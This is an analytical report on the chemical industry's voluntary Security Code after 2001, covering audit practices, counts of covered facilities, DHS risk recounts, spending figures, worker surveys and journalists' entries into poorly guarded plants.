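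The auditor might also never have visited the plant, because certification covered headquarters and only a sample of facilities, while site verification covered every site in the top three tiers. GAO reported in 2003 that headquarters would need certificates by December 2005. A few months after that deadline, the association had more than 120 members, and Phillips wrote that auditors had certified more than 50 headquarters and an estimated 100 facilities. She expected 50 more certifications at small companies by the end of 2006, and about 300 certified facilities by the end of 2007. That would be around 15 percent of the 2,000 facilities that GAO said ACC's members operated. Members must renew their certificates every three years, according to *Chemical Responsible Care*, a page by BSI, a company that carries out such audits.

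| | Site verification | Certification audit |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Every site in Tiers 1 to 3 | Headquarters and a sample of facilities |
| How often | Once | Every three years |
| Who did it | An outsider whom the company chose | An auditor from a firm approved for the programme |
| What it covered | Physical measures that the company had selected | The management system, including security programmes and corrective actions |
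| What record it left | The company's own note | A certificate, and a report of the company's status to ACC |
| Did it judge whether security was adequate? | No | No |

The auditors were more tightly controlled than the site verifiers. According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care RCMS Illustrating Progress and Performance Third Party Audits*, audit firms had to meet ACC's criteria, and a national accreditation board monitored them. Phillips counted more than a dozen approved firms in 2006.

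ACC required companies to pass their audits on a fixed timetable and to report their status to it. The public could see much less than the auditor did. For example, in its *Management System Certificate* (2011) for the US headquarters of the chemical company BASF, the certification firm DNV confirmed that the headquarters conformed to RCMS and listed security within the scope of the certificate, but gave no findings.

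Canada's chemical association receives more from auditors than ACC does. *Report Template of "other Responsible Care® Commitments"* (Bear, 2025), an auditor's report on BASF's plant in Cornwall, Ontario, went directly to the association, which posted it on its website. Attackers could use detailed findings about security, which is a good argument against publishing them, but not against giving them to an association that can keep them safe. If ACC had received the auditors' findings on security, it could have looked for weaknesses that recurred at several companies.

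### Two versions of GAO's 2005 testimony

John Stephenson, a GAO director, testified on chemical security before a Senate committee on 27 April 2005. Two published copies of his testimony have different one-page summaries. According to the copy on GAO's website, about 1,100 facilities in the voluntary programme undergo third-party verification that they have installed the physical improvements they identified. According to the Senate committee's copy, these facilities submit to an independent audit of their security programmes and processes, "but not the adequacy of their security efforts".

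The two summaries describe different checks. In the body of both copies, Stephenson described how local police or emergency services verified physical measures, then the new requirement that independent auditors certify management systems. The website copy corrects small errors in the Senate copy, including the name of an engineering society, so it is probably the later text. GAO may therefore have reworded the summary for accuracy.

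The Senate wording suggests that auditors were already examining security programmes at all 1,100 facilities, but certification was only beginning in April 2005 and had reached about 100 facilities a year later. The website's narrower wording was accurate for most sites at that time. Neither version says that an outsider had judged whether a plant's security was adequate.

### Sanctions and public reporting

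ACC's ultimate sanction was expulsion. Its officials told GAO that, as of April 2002, they had never expelled a member for failing to comply with Responsible Care. The board adopted the Security Code two months later, so this record covers only ACC's older codes. In 2003 GAO concluded that ACC had no enforcement mechanism to ensure that members complied. GAO's 2006 account of ACC's programme gave no newer count of expulsions, but it reported that the National Association of Chemical Distributors had expelled 20 companies under its own programme.

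After the final deadline of 30 June 2005, ACC could act against members that had missed it. By early October, executives at 95 percent of member companies had signed the closing statement on the whole code, and about 7 of the 135 members had not. GAO did not report any action against them. Only three months had passed since the deadline, and some of these companies may only have been late with the paperwork. ACC later set out a formal response to one kind of failure, making members that do not fulfil their audit obligations subject to its governance process.

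ACC officials told GAO that a number of members had left over the previous few years because of the cost of complying with Responsible Care. This suggests that the programme made real demands, though the officials did not say how much of the cost came from security. The code no longer applied to a company once it left, even though its plants and chemicals were still there. Expelling a careless member might therefore have protected ACC's reputation without making the people near its plants any safer, so ACC had a reason to keep such a company and put pressure on it.

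Publicity was another way to apply pressure. GAO reported in 2003 that ACC would start publishing, in 2004, the percentage of members' facilities that had completed their assessments and verifications on schedule. Phillips wrote in 2006 that ACC's website had performance data for individual companies and the industry, but she did not say which data concerned security. The percentage could show whether members were keeping to the timetable, but people living near a particular plant could not learn from it whether that plant had finished or whether its assessment had found the right weak points.

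## How many facilities the code reached

The Security Code bound members of the American Chemistry Council (ACC). It also bound members of SOCMA, the association of small specialty producers, for almost three years after SOCMA adopted it in December 2002. Members of the two associations together had about 7 percent of the sites on EPA's register of hazardous chemicals. Their share of the most dangerous sites could have been much higher or lower, and no federal agency knew what it was.

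### Members' facilities

GAO published three counts between 2003 and 2006 that are easy to confuse:

| Count | Published | What it includes | Share of the 15,000 RMP facilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | GAO, March 2003 | RMP facilities that ACC members owned or operated | 1,000 ÷ 15,000 = 6.7% |
| About 1,100 | GAO, April 2005 | RMP facilities of ACC and SOCMA members | 1,077 ÷ 15,000 = 7.2% |
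| About 2,000 | GAO, January 2006 | All facilities of ACC's 135 member companies, about half of them RMP facilities | Not comparable |

GAO got from 1,000 to 1,100 RMP facilities by adding the SOCMA sites that ACC's figure had missed. It rounded both to 7 percent of all RMP facilities. SOCMA had 160 member companies, but GAO left out the 36 that also belonged to ACC. The other 124 ran 273 facilities, including 77 RMP facilities. SOCMA's adoption of the code therefore raised the share of RMP facilities under it by about half a percentage point.

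That gain lasted until October 2005, when SOCMA replaced Responsible Care with its own programme. The new programme still required vulnerability assessments, but the 77 sites no longer came under ACC's code. By January 2006, when GAO published its report, the number of RMP facilities under the code was back to about 1,000.

Dividing 2,000 by 15,000 gives 13 percent, almost double the true share, because all of the 15,000 sites are on EPA's register but only about half of the 2,000 are. A correct share for all 2,000 would need a count of every US site that makes, stores or handles chemicals in any amount, and GAO had no such figure.

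The members' other 1,000 sites still came under the code, but they and some of the RMP facilities started in Tier 4, where the duties were lighter. The full set of duties therefore probably applied to at most about half of the 2,000 facilities.

By 2003, almost 90 partner companies outside the association, most of them in transport, had also agreed to carry out the Responsible Care codes and report on them. GAO found it unclear how far they had done so and did not add their sites to its counts.

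ACC's membership fell from 180 companies in November 2001 to 135 by GAO's 2006 report, yet GAO put the number of members' RMP facilities at about 1,000 in both 2003 and 2006. Perhaps the companies that left had few such facilities, or GAO repeated a round number. GAO also kept its rough total of 15,000 RMP facilities, although EPA's count of regulated processes dropped from 20,670 to 19,828 between the two reports, mostly in farming and water treatment. If the number of facilities fell in the same way, ACC's share would have risen slightly without the code reaching another plant.

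The code's reach looks greater when measured against chemical manufacturers alone. In 2005 GAO put the number of sites that manufactured the listed chemicals at about 4,000. If all of ACC's RMP facilities were manufacturing sites, ACC members ran a quarter of those sites.

### The federal recount of dangerous sites

The 15,000 RMP facilities include both small farm depots and plants with more than a million people in range, so a share of the total is a poor guide to how much of the danger the code covered. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in November 2002, tried to pick out the sites that mattered most. A presidential directive had made it the lead agency for the chemical sector in December 2003, in place of EPA. DHS narrowed the list in four steps:

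1. It started with EPA's database of RMP facilities.
2. It removed duplicate entries and 3,000 sites that it believed had closed or had cut their stocks below the threshold.
3. It set aside 8,000 sites that belonged to other sectors, such as water treatment plants and distributors of fertilizer and pesticides. About 4,000 remained.
4. It estimated how many people an attack on each remaining site could affect.

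At about 3,400 sites, a worst-case release could affect more than 1,000 people, and at 272 of them it could affect more than 50,000.

In the fourth step, DHS departed from EPA's method. EPA's vulnerable zone is a full circle around the site because nobody can know in advance which way the wind will blow, but in a real release the gas drifts downwind and covers only part of the circle. DHS decided that a toxic cloud would spread over an angle of at most 60 degrees, a sixth of the circle, and reduced the population estimates accordingly.

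If 300,000 people live spread evenly around a plant, EPA's method gives 300,000, while a cloud 60 degrees wide would cover 50,000 of them. But if 200,000 of them live in a town on one side, a cloud drifting towards the town could reach all 200,000, and dividing EPA's figure by six would give a number that is far too low. GAO did not explain how DHS handled such cases.

Other changes raised the estimates. DHS assumed that attackers would release everything on the site, not just the contents of the largest vessel. It also compared the daytime and nighttime populations nearby, which matters for a plant surrounded by offices. Because some changes lowered the estimates and others raised them, dividing EPA's worst-case counts by six does not produce the DHS figures.

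It is also unclear how much harm DHS meant by "affect". In March 2005 it used the same threshold of 50,000 people for a grant programme that paid for security equipment around plants, and found 259 eligible chemical sites. DHS officials told GAO that 50,000 people lived close enough to these sites for "some portion" to be at risk of death or serious injury. The programme's written guidance instead described sites where an attack could kill or seriously injure 50,000 people or more. The officials' description fits the method better, since DHS was estimating how many people a cloud could reach and had no data on how many would die.

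EPA objected to the second step. Its officials did not accept that the database contained 3,000 sites that had closed or left the programme. They thought DHS might have processed the data incorrectly and offered to help interpret it. DHS officials replied that EPA was a safety agency that could add little to a security analysis of the data, although DHS later told GAO it was open to working with EPA on the method. GAO reported no objection from EPA to the narrower cloud, and EPA officials had explained that a real cloud would generally reach only a fraction of the people in the circle.

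After removing the 3,000 disputed sites, DHS kept about a third of the rest as chemical facilities, and about 85 percent of those passed the 1,000-person test. If all 3,000 were active and resembled the other sites, removing them left about 850 entries off the list, which would otherwise have had about 4,250.

### Members' share of the most dangerous sites

DHS could not work out how many of the 3,400 sites came under the code, because it had no data on how many RMP facilities belonged to the industry's associations. Comparing ACC's list of members' sites with the federal list would have answered the question, but GAO did not report that anyone had done this. The published totals still put a ceiling on the share:

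| Group of sites | Number | Highest possible share held by ACC members |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers of the listed chemicals | About 4,000 | 25% |
| Sites where a release could affect more than 1,000 people | About 3,400 | 29% |
| Sites where a release could affect more than 50,000 people | 272 | 100% |

DHS drew its list of 3,400 sites from EPA's register, so the only ACC facilities that could be on it were its 1,000 or so RMP sites. Even if all of them were, at least 70 percent of the listed sites belonged to companies outside ACC. With SOCMA's 77 sites included, the two groups' combined share could be at most 32 percent. If EPA was right about the 3,000 sites, the maximum for ACC alone falls to about 24 percent.

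The totals don't show how many of the 272 sites at the top belonged to ACC members, who had enough facilities to own all of them but could have owned very few. The number of members' sites in Tier 1 would have helped, because ACC's index gave weight to the population in range, but GAO did not break down its counts by tier.

ACC preferred to describe its reach by output. It told GAO that its members accounted for nearly 90 percent of basic industrial chemical production. Its president, Jack Gerard, later said in Security Magazine, a trade publication, that ACC's 133 members had about 85 percent of US chemical production capacity. The measures differ, but both figures support the view that the code covered most of the chemical manufacturing industry.

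Production is a poor measure of danger, however. A plant can produce a lot of a chemical in a year while keeping little of it on site, and a town waterworks that makes no chemicals may store tons of chlorine near thousands of homes. In 2003 an EPA official told GAO that, according to the RMP data, the largest quantities of the most dangerous chemicals were at facilities that used chemicals rather than manufactured them. GAO's examples included farm suppliers and water plants.

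GAO published no figures to support the official's remark. The quantity of a chemical also does not determine how many people it threatens, since a depot with a large ammonia tank may stand in open country. But EPA collected the data, so the remark deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, and it weakens any claim that ACC's 90 percent of production represents 90 percent of the danger.

The 8,000 sites that DHS set aside in its recount included many of the users the EPA official had in mind. DHS removed the sites because other sectors were responsible for them, without finding that they were safe. Some wastewater plants stayed among the 272, which DHS said was unintentional. A list of all dangerous sites in the country would have been longer than 3,400, and ACC members' highest possible share would have been lower than 29 percent.

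### Compliance as members reported it

Within the association, the reported results were good. ACC's figures, as GAO published them, can be set against the code's deadlines:

| Task | Final deadline | What ACC reported |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the sites | June 2002 | All companies had finished by June 2002 |
| Assess vulnerabilities | 31 December 2003 | All 2,000 facilities had finished as of May 2004 |
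| Complete outside verification | 31 March 2005 | Most members had finished by April 2005, and almost all by GAO's January 2006 report |
| Sign a statement on the whole code | 30 June 2005 | 95 percent of companies had signed by early October 2005 |

At the unnamed company whose assessment procedure ACC reproduced in its guide, a team of five to eight people spent six to eight days on interviews and ratings. If that was typical, full assessments at 1,000 sites would have taken between 30,000 and 64,000 person-days, nearly all of them within 18 months. Some teams may have been smaller or quicker, and the total of 2,000 presumably includes the lighter assessments that Tier 4 allowed.

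Some members also missed the last verification deadline, at the end of March 2005, since "most" and "almost all" both mean that some had still not finished. The assessment figure dates from five months after the final deadline, so it does not establish that every site finished on time.

ACC calculated the 95 percent by company, so a firm with one small plant counted as much as a firm with fifty. The roughly seven companies that had not signed could have run very few of the 2,000 facilities or a sizeable share of them. The rate also covers only companies that were still members. If 90 of an association's 100 members comply and five of the other ten resign, the compliance rate rises from 90 to about 95 percent without any change at a plant. Some companies did leave ACC because of the cost of Responsible Care, but GAO did not report how many or whether they had been behind on security.

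Executives who signed the statement declared that their companies had management systems in place for physical security, computer security and the distribution chain from suppliers through transport to customers. The statement covered more than outside verification did, but it was weaker evidence because it relied on the company's own word. SOCMA's results were also self-reported. In September 2005 it told GAO that all its members had reported completing assessments and that 98 percent had reported installing security measures and having them verified.

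### What members spent

ACC estimated that its members had spent $2 billion on security between September 2001 and GAO's January 2006 report. That averages about $15 million for each of the 135 companies, or $1 million for each of the 2,000 facilities. Spending varied widely, since a major chemical complex needs far more protection than a small laboratory, but GAO gave no breakdown by type of site or measure.

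The American Chemistry Council later published larger totals in a statement reproduced in Chemical Online's *Industry Asks For Long-Term Regulation Of Chemical Plant Security* (2010), in *Chemical Security*, a fact sheet that appears to date from 2021, and in *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers 2025* (2025).

| Published | Source | Total | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2006 | GAO | $2 billion | Since 11 September 2001 |
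| About 2007 | Security Magazine | Nearly $3 billion | Five years since the code took effect |
| March 2010 | Chemical Online | More than $8 billion | "Past decade" |
| Apparently 2021 | American Chemistry Council | More than $25 billion | "Past decade" |
| 2025 | American Chemistry Council | More than $27 billion | Since 11 September 2001 |

The later spending totals are inconsistent as labelled. If members spent $8 billion in the decade to early 2010 and another $25 billion in the decade to 2021, they had spent $33 billion by 2021, yet the 2025 total for the whole period since the attacks is $27 billion. Most likely, the $25 billion was also a running total since 2001 and the fact sheet gave the wrong period. Federal security rules also applied to many chemical plants from 2007, so spending after that date can't be attributed to the code alone.

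The $2 billion estimate is the most useful figure for the code's early years, though it too includes money that members would have spent without the code. Many members had improved security in the months after the attacks, before the code existed, and about 270 of their sites also came under a federal port security law passed in 2002. Nobody outside ACC appears to have checked the estimate, but it still suggests that members made a serious effort.

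Spending is still a poor measure of protection. At the hypothetical chlorine plant, all four measures would have added to ACC's total, although the rail siding stayed open. A company that cut its chlorine stock by ordering smaller deliveries might have removed much of the danger and added almost nothing to the total. There was also no agreed level of security to compare the spending with, and industry officials told GAO that companies lacked guidance on how much security was adequate. In June 2006 GAO repeated ACC's $2 billion estimate and noted that nobody had comprehensively assessed security at the nation's chemical facilities.

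EPA already held worst-case estimates that could have supplied some of the data for a better measure. Adding them up for ACC's members each year would have shown whether their plants were becoming less dangerous to their neighbours, but not how well guards and fences worked. The nearest model for testing those was the mock attacks that nuclear power plants had to stage. The code called for drills but did not require mock attacks.

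## What inspectors, auditors and workers saw at the plants

ACC could not compare its members' progress reports with their vulnerability assessments, because it never saw the assessments. Its spokesman, Chris VandenHeuvel, explained in Government Executive's *Easy Targets* (2003) that the association had no secure place to keep them and no security experts on its staff. Most of the direct evidence about security at the plants therefore comes from federal officials who visited them, union leaders who worked there and journalists who walked in.

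### Visits by federal officials

Justice Department staff made the first visits, going to 11 plants for the department's interim report. Most of the visits took place before 11 September 2001, while the staff were developing the Sandia assessment method. According to GAO, they found security comparable to that at other industrial sites. However, security that suits an ordinary factory may be too weak for one that holds tons of chlorine. Justice also thought that some plants might need better security systems and other ways to limit the harm from an attack. GAO warned that the results from 11 plants did not apply to the whole industry.

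Justice blamed a lack of money for the missing final report, which had been due in August 2002. It had tried to use its counterterrorism fund in 2000, but the Appropriations Committee objected. GAO replied that Justice had not asked for extra money in 2001 or 2002 and could have moved some from its general budget. In February 2003 Congress directed that $3 million for the assessments go to DHS, and Justice concluded that DHS was now responsible for the work.

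GAO made its own visits for its 2003 report. It picked 27 chemical manufacturing sites from EPA's register, all in the highest-risk tier and in the states with the largest quantities of hazardous chemicals. It gave the list to ACC, which contacted the sites and found eight willing to host a visit. GAO visited six of them and one other site that it had approached itself.

All the ACC sites that GAO visited had ranked themselves on time and were on schedule with the code. Several had formed an assessment team of security and process safety experts. They had also started improvements without waiting for the assessments. GAO saw new fences, added or upgraded cameras, more guards, more vehicle inspections and tighter control over entry to key areas. The sites planned more training and drills, and wanted to make sure contractors' staff had background checks.

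These visits are good evidence that some plants did real work early, but poor evidence about the rest. The hosts had volunteered, and ACC, which had an interest in the result, had recruited most of them. GAO did not report whether the other 19 sites had refused, failed to reply or belonged to companies outside the association. With six of the 27 sites known to be on schedule, the true share could be anywhere from 22 to 100 percent. The schedule also required little by March 2003, when GAO finished its work, because no site had to install anything until the end of that year. Plants that bought equipment before the assessment acted promptly, but before anyone had studied where the weak points were.

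EPA officials visited about 30 high-risk plants to discuss security and suggest sources of help. Each plant decided whether to meet them, and EPA did not document how far companies had carried out security measures.

By the time of GAO's January 2006 report, DHS had assessed 38 chemical facilities, equal to about 1 percent of the 3,400 it considered most hazardous. These site assistance visits were meant to help owners, and DHS suggested improvements to them. It could not enter most chemical plants without permission. In November 2003 DHS also announced that National Guard troops had visited about 150 sensitive sites, more than half of them chemical facilities. It gave no details, the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review reported in *Chemical sites still vulnerable* (2003).

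### The union survey of 2004

Union officials saw the plants on ordinary working days, without needing an invitation. Between March and June 2004, the Paper, Allied-Industrial, Chemical and Energy Workers International Union (PACE) mailed a questionnaire to its local leaders at 189 sites it had identified as RMP facilities. Leaders at 133 of the sites (70 percent), in 37 states, replied.

Lippin, McQuiston and colleagues (2006), in *Chemical Plants Remain Vulnerable to Terrorists*, analysed the 125 sites where the respondent thought there were enough hazardous materials to cause a catastrophe on the site. At 100 of these, the respondent thought the surrounding area was in danger too. The answers about what companies had done since the attacks included the following:

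| Action since 11 September 2001 | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved systems to guard and secure the plant | 73% | 23% | 4% |
| Assessed vulnerabilities | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Improved training and procedures to prevent attacks | 38% | 54% | 8% |
| Updated the emergency plan for the community | 21% | 34% | 45% |
| Reduced the volume of hazardous substances | 17% | 60% | 23% |

Companies had concentrated on guarding their chemicals and had seldom reduced them, although a plant that had cut its stocks before the attacks could truthfully have answered "no" to the last question. The outside checks in ACC's code also focused on guarding.

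Twenty-eight percent of the leaders reported that their company had trained no employees to respond to an attack since September 2001, and 34 percent reported no training in how to prevent one. Three-quarters thought that union members at their site needed more training.

The workers' overall assessment depends on how one counts their answers. Reuters' *Refinery and Chemical Workers Are Not Ready for an Attack, Says Survey* reported that 38 percent believed their company had effectively prepared to respond. Lippin and colleagues reported that only 18 percent rated the steps to prevent an attack as more than "slightly effective", with similar results for preparing to respond. Reuters may have counted some of the "slightly effective" answers as favourable.

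The survey cannot be used to judge the Security Code, because the published results do not separate chemical plants from other sites, or ACC members from other companies. Of the 125 sites, 40 were chemical plants, 32 were paper mills, 30 were oil refineries and 23 belonged to other industries. About 15 union leaders answered that their company had not assessed its vulnerabilities. All 15 could have worked at paper mills and refineries, so their answers do not necessarily contradict ACC's report that all its members' facilities had finished their assessments by then.

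The answers also reflected local leaders' perceptions. Companies kept their assessments confidential, so a leader could easily have been unaware of one, and the large number of "don't know" answers suggests that many were. The union favoured binding rules and a larger role for workers in security planning. Seven of the paper's ten authors worked for the union or belonged to it, according to Lippin and colleagues' disclosures. A federal health institute paid for the union's part of the work.

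### Reporters at the tanks

In April 2002 Carl Prine, a reporter at the Pittsburgh Tribune-Review, began a series on plants that he had entered uninvited, in daylight, with a press badge and a camera. *Lax security exposes lethal chemical supplies* (2002), the first article, covered 30 industrial sites in western Pennsylvania. About half were chemical plants, and the others were water and sewage works that stored chlorine. At most of them he could walk or drive right up to tanks, pipes and control rooms. By May, before ACC adopted its code, he had found similar weaknesses in Baltimore, Chicago and Houston, for a total of more than 60 plants.

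At 5:30 a.m. on 29 August 2002, after the code's adoption, the activist Diane Wilson climbed a barbed-wire fence at Union Carbide's plant in Seadrift, Texas, and chained herself to a tower about 70 feet up. Government Executive reported that no one noticed her until about 7.

From August 2003, Prine and the CBS programme 60 Minutes together inspected more than 50 plants in four months. The programme concentrated on high-risk plants in large cities, according to a summary by IRE (2003), an association of investigative journalists. Its report, CBS News' *U.S. Plants*, described unlocked gates, dilapidated fences and unprotected tanks. At Neville Chemical, near Pittsburgh, Prine and the correspondent Steve Kroft went through an open gate and reached tanks of boron trifluoride, a gas that can kill at very low concentrations. Employees waved at them. The company had told EPA that a release could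 threaten nearly 38,000 people. The police cited the journalists for trespassing only after they had left the tanks and spoken to the plant's head of security.

A plant that let a reporter reach its tanks with a camera would probably not have stopped a trained, armed group, so the entries are strong evidence about the plants concerned. Keeping a reporter out is much easier than stopping an armed attack, so a plant that managed it might still have failed against a trained group. The entries do not give a failure rate for the industry, because the reporters chose which plants to visit and, for 2003, neither Prine nor CBS published how many had kept them out.

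One site that Prine revisited had an open rail line, like the hypothetical chlorine plant. After he got into the chemical distributor Univar's yard at Bunola, Pennsylvania, in 2002, the company put up high fences, hired round-the-clock guards, installed cameras and fortified its river dock. It left the railway track open because, it said, federal safety law did not allow it to fence off the stretch where a chlorine tanker parked every day. In 2003 Prine and the CBS team walked up the track four times without being noticed and reached 90 tons of chlorine. By EPA's figures, a single tanker there endangered 1.2 million people.

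### Members' sites and ACC's answer

Greg Lebedev, ACC's president, called the Neville Chemical visit "an absolutely unacceptable security situation". He suggested it was an exception and that most of the country's 15,000 facilities were secure. He also said that Neville had left ACC, although the association's website still listed it as a member. EHS Today's *Chemical Industry Admits Security Lapses Unacceptable; Legislation Needed* (2003) reproduces a statement in which he asked for federal oversight that would also cover companies outside the association.

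Some of the plants certainly belonged to members. Carol Andress of Environmental Defense, an environmental group, gave a Senate committee a list in July 2005. The Working Group on Community Right-to-Know, which campaigned for companies to remove dangerous chemicals, had compiled it to rebut ACC's suggestion that reporters were getting into plants the code did not cover. It contains 21 sites and companies where reporters had got in or found lax security:

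- ten sites of companies that were ACC members in June 2005, including Dow, W.R. Grace and Nalco
- eight sites of companies that had been members when the reporters investigated them, including Neville
- three railways that took part in Responsible Care as partner companies

The list is evidence against the claim that only outsiders had a problem, but it is weak evidence about the code. The group gave no dates for the visits. Five of the ten current members' sites were in Chicago or Houston and came from Prine's work, so he probably visited them in spring 2002, before the code existed. At Dow the entry was "incidental" and not near any tanks. The ten sites are also only half a percent of the 2,000 that members ran. Lebedev may be right that lapses were exceptional, but this cannot be checked without knowing how many members' plants the reporters tried to enter.

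Andress described a Baltimore plant that had already passed ACC's third-party check and also came under the federal port security law and a city ordinance on chemical plant security. A reporter went through an unguarded gate, reached two fully loaded chlorine rail cars and left unchallenged. This is consistent with the verifiers' task, which was to confirm that a company had installed the measures it had chosen. But Andress did not name the plant or date the visit, and she was arguing for a law that would require safer chemicals, so the case needs confirmation from another source.

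### The comparison that nobody made

Many companies tightened security after September 2001 whether or not they belonged to ACC. To isolate the code's effect, someone would have had to test the same plants before and after it, both inside and outside ACC. Suppose an uninvited visitor could reach the tanks at 60 percent of members' plants in early 2002 and 20 percent in 2005. If the share at similar plants outside ACC had fallen from 60 to 50 percent over the same period, the code would account for much of the members' improvement. If it had also fallen to 20 percent, the code would probably have added little.

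Prine came closest to providing the first half of such a test. He had visited more than 60 plants before the code existed, some of them members' sites, and he went back to several in 2003. But the return visits he described in most detail were to Univar, a Sony factory, a steel mill and a waterworks, and none of these appears among the ACC members on the Working Group's list. He also went back too early, since his article and the broadcast both came out on 16 November 2003, six weeks before even the members' most urgent sites had to have their measures in place.

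The last installation deadline passed at the end of 2004. In May 2005 a New York Times reporter and a photographer drove back and forth past a chlorine plant in Kearny, New Jersey, for five minutes, taking pictures, and no one approached them. About 12 million people were within range of a chlorine release from the plant. The two did not try to get in, and the Working Group did not list the plant as a member's site.

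## Why distributors and other chemical firms stayed outside

By the end of 2005, about 14,000 of the 15,000 RMP facilities were outside the Security Code of the American Chemistry Council (ACC). Some of their owners followed another association's rules. For its January 2006 report, GAO interviewed all 16 associations on the Chemical Sector Coordinating Council, the body through which the industry dealt with the Department of Homeland Security. Three of them required members to assess their vulnerabilities, act on the results and have an outsider check the work: ACC, the National Association of Chemical Distributors (NACD) and SOCMA, the association of small specialty producers.

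ACC's members had about 1,000 RMP facilities, NACD's had at least 350, and SOCMA's had another 77. Together they had about 1,430, or 9.5 percent of all RMP facilities. The true figure could be slightly lower if some companies belonged to both ACC and NACD, or higher because the NACD count is a minimum.

### The distributors' own programme

NACD's members store, blend, repackage and deliver chemicals that other companies make. In 2006 it had 253 member companies with about 1,380 facilities in the United States and Canada, most of them warehouses. It created its own code, the Responsible Distribution Process, in 1991 and made it a condition of membership.

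Nash traces the programme to pressure from suppliers. Responsible Care required ACC's members to audit the distributors that handled their products, and supply contracts let them do so freely. A distributor with several suppliers faced several audits, each with its own protocol. NACD's members wanted a single audit that every supplier would accept. They wrote their own programme instead of adopting ACC's because many of them also bought from manufacturers outside ACC.

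NACD made its checks stricter over the next decade. It began with self-assessments and suspended several companies that missed the July 1992 deadline. All of them later complied and rejoined. From October 1994 members had to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and three companies lost their membership in 1995 for refusing. In 1998 NACD voted for on-site audits by a single contractor, and nine companies lost their membership for refusing them. A company that failed its audit had a year to correct the faults and had to pay for a second audit.

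In April 2002 NACD added security duties for its members, who had to develop a security programme, scrutinize the security of the trucking companies they hired and check that customers were buying chemicals for a proper use. Gibson (2018) told a Senate committee that distributors were the first part of the chemical industry to make security measures mandatory. NACD did act two months before ACC's board adopted its code, but ACC had already announced in February that security programmes would be compulsory for its members.

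| | ACC's Security Code | NACD's Responsible Distribution Process |
|---|---|---|
| Security duties adopted | June 2002 | April 2002 |
| Vulnerability assessment | Due between December 2002 and December 2003 | Required from January 2006, due by June 2006 |
| Who verified | An outsider whom the company chose | A firm that NACD chose |
| What the verifier confirmed | That physical measures were in place | That the company followed all required practices, including those on security |
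| How often | Once, with separate audits of management systems every three years | Every three years |
| Expulsions | None as of April 2002 | 20 companies by January 2006 |

NACD had the stronger verification system, because its members could not choose a friendly verifier and the verifier returned. But ACC's members had to study how someone might attack their sites at least two and a half years before NACD's members did. In 2004 an NACD verifier could confirm that a warehouse had a security programme even if nobody had assessed its weak points.

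The 20 expulsions show that NACD was willing to lose members, but they are weak evidence about security. Nash describes twelve expulsions, all over environmental policies and audits. If GAO's 20 include those twelve, at most eight companies were expelled over security, and GAO did not report whether any were.

Nash argues that NACD could be strict because its members' customers and suppliers cared about the result. A group of 18 chemical manufacturers paid for an additional, optional inspection of distributors that handled particularly hazardous chemicals. For example, the standard audit confirmed that a distributor had a written procedure for unloading trucks, while this inspection recorded how staff actually unloaded them. Manufacturers used the reports to decide whether to do business with a distributor, which gave distributors a commercial reason to do well.

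### Why SOCMA dropped Responsible Care

In September 2005, after licensing Responsible Care from ACC for 15 years, SOCMA announced that it would not renew the licence. Its members began work on SOCMA's replacement programme, ChemStewards, in January 2006.

Joseph Acker, SOCMA's president, explained the decision to two trade magazines. In Pharmaceutical Technology's *SOCMA Launches ChemStewards Program* (2006), he called Responsible Care "really a one-size-fits-all approach" that ACC had developed for large manufacturers, and said SOCMA had spent 18 months reviewing it. In Chemical Processing's *SOCMA makes a momentous move* (2005), he said that about half of SOCMA's 280 or so members had sales below $25 million and fewer than 100 employees. Some 40 percent of those small firms had no manager for environment, health, safety and security. At those firms, about 56 in all, someone would have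 had to run the programme alongside another job.

Acker also said that money was not the reason, at least for SOCMA, which paid ACC no fees for the programme. That does not show what the programme cost SOCMA's members. Ten years later, SOCMA's *ChemStewards Celebrates 10 years of EHS&S Excellence* (2015) gave the same account, that members had asked for a programme tailored to their needs.

The cost of certification may also have influenced the decision, although Acker did not say so. EPA had described a plan for SOCMA's members to adopt Responsible Care's new management system, with outside certification, from 2004. An 18-month review that ended in September 2005 would have begun in about March 2004, just as certification was due to start. SOCMA still required outside checks, which it modelled on NACD's, and gave members until the end of 2008 to pass an on-site verification.

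ChemStewards had three tiers, which worked differently from the tiers in the Security Code. ACC's tiers depended on how dangerous a site was. A SOCMA member chose its own tier according to how much it felt able to do, and Acker expected 40 to 50 companies to start at the lowest. The main security rules applied at every tier, so a company could not avoid a vulnerability assessment by choosing a low one:

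| Subject | Security Code | ChemStewards |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment and physical measures | All sites, with a lighter assessment in Tier 4 | All sites |
| Outside verification of the measures | Sites in Tiers 1 to 3 | RMP facilities |
| Computer security | Covered | No specific requirement |
| Suppliers, customers and transport | Covered | No specific requirement |

The change made little difference to physical security. Sites that were not RMP facilities had started in ACC's Tier 4, so few can have lost a check they would otherwise have had. SOCMA's members did, however, give up the specific duties on computers and the supply chain. SOCMA told GAO that computer security mattered far less to small firms because most of them did not run their plants with control systems that a hacker could disrupt. That argument was reasonable for those plants, but it was a poor reason to exempt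 the members that did use such systems.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found SOCMA's new ChemStewards programme less prescriptive than ACC's process safety code, according to the CSB's *Status Change Summary*. The board had wanted the programme to cover hazards from chemical reactions and concluded that it was not built to evaluate them. ChemStewards has lasted, and SOCMA's *ChemStewards White Paper* (2026) describes a revision meant to turn it from a compliance framework into a risk-based system.

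Matthew Barmasse, a safety director at the chemical maker ISOCHEM, had already argued against uniform rules before a Senate committee on behalf of SOCMA. Barmasse (2005) explained in *Chemical Facility Security* that SOCMA's members make chemicals in batches, often at short notice, so the hazards at a site can change from week to week. Many of their plants are in ordinary industrial parks and do not look like chemical works. He argued that both features make an attack harder to plan and the site less attractive as a target.

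This is a fair argument for judging each site separately, but it does not show that small plants are safe. Stock that keeps changing is also harder for a plant's own managers to assess. The argument fits ISOCHEM poorly, because its plant near Buffalo mainly made phosgene, a highly toxic gas, and products derived from it. ISOCHEM had spent more than $750,000 on security since the attacks, so it seems to have taken the danger seriously.

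### The other associations

GAO's report has an appendix that describes what each of the 16 associations asked of its members. The table sorts them by strength:

| What the association asked | Associations | Members' RMP facilities |
|---|---|---|
| Follow security rules, with outside verification | ACC and its Chlorine Chemistry Council; NACD; SOCMA | About 1,430 |
| Write a security plan, with an inspector to confirm that it existed | CropLife America (pesticide makers and farm suppliers), for farm depots in a stewardship scheme | About 30 factories and most of 1,100 depots |
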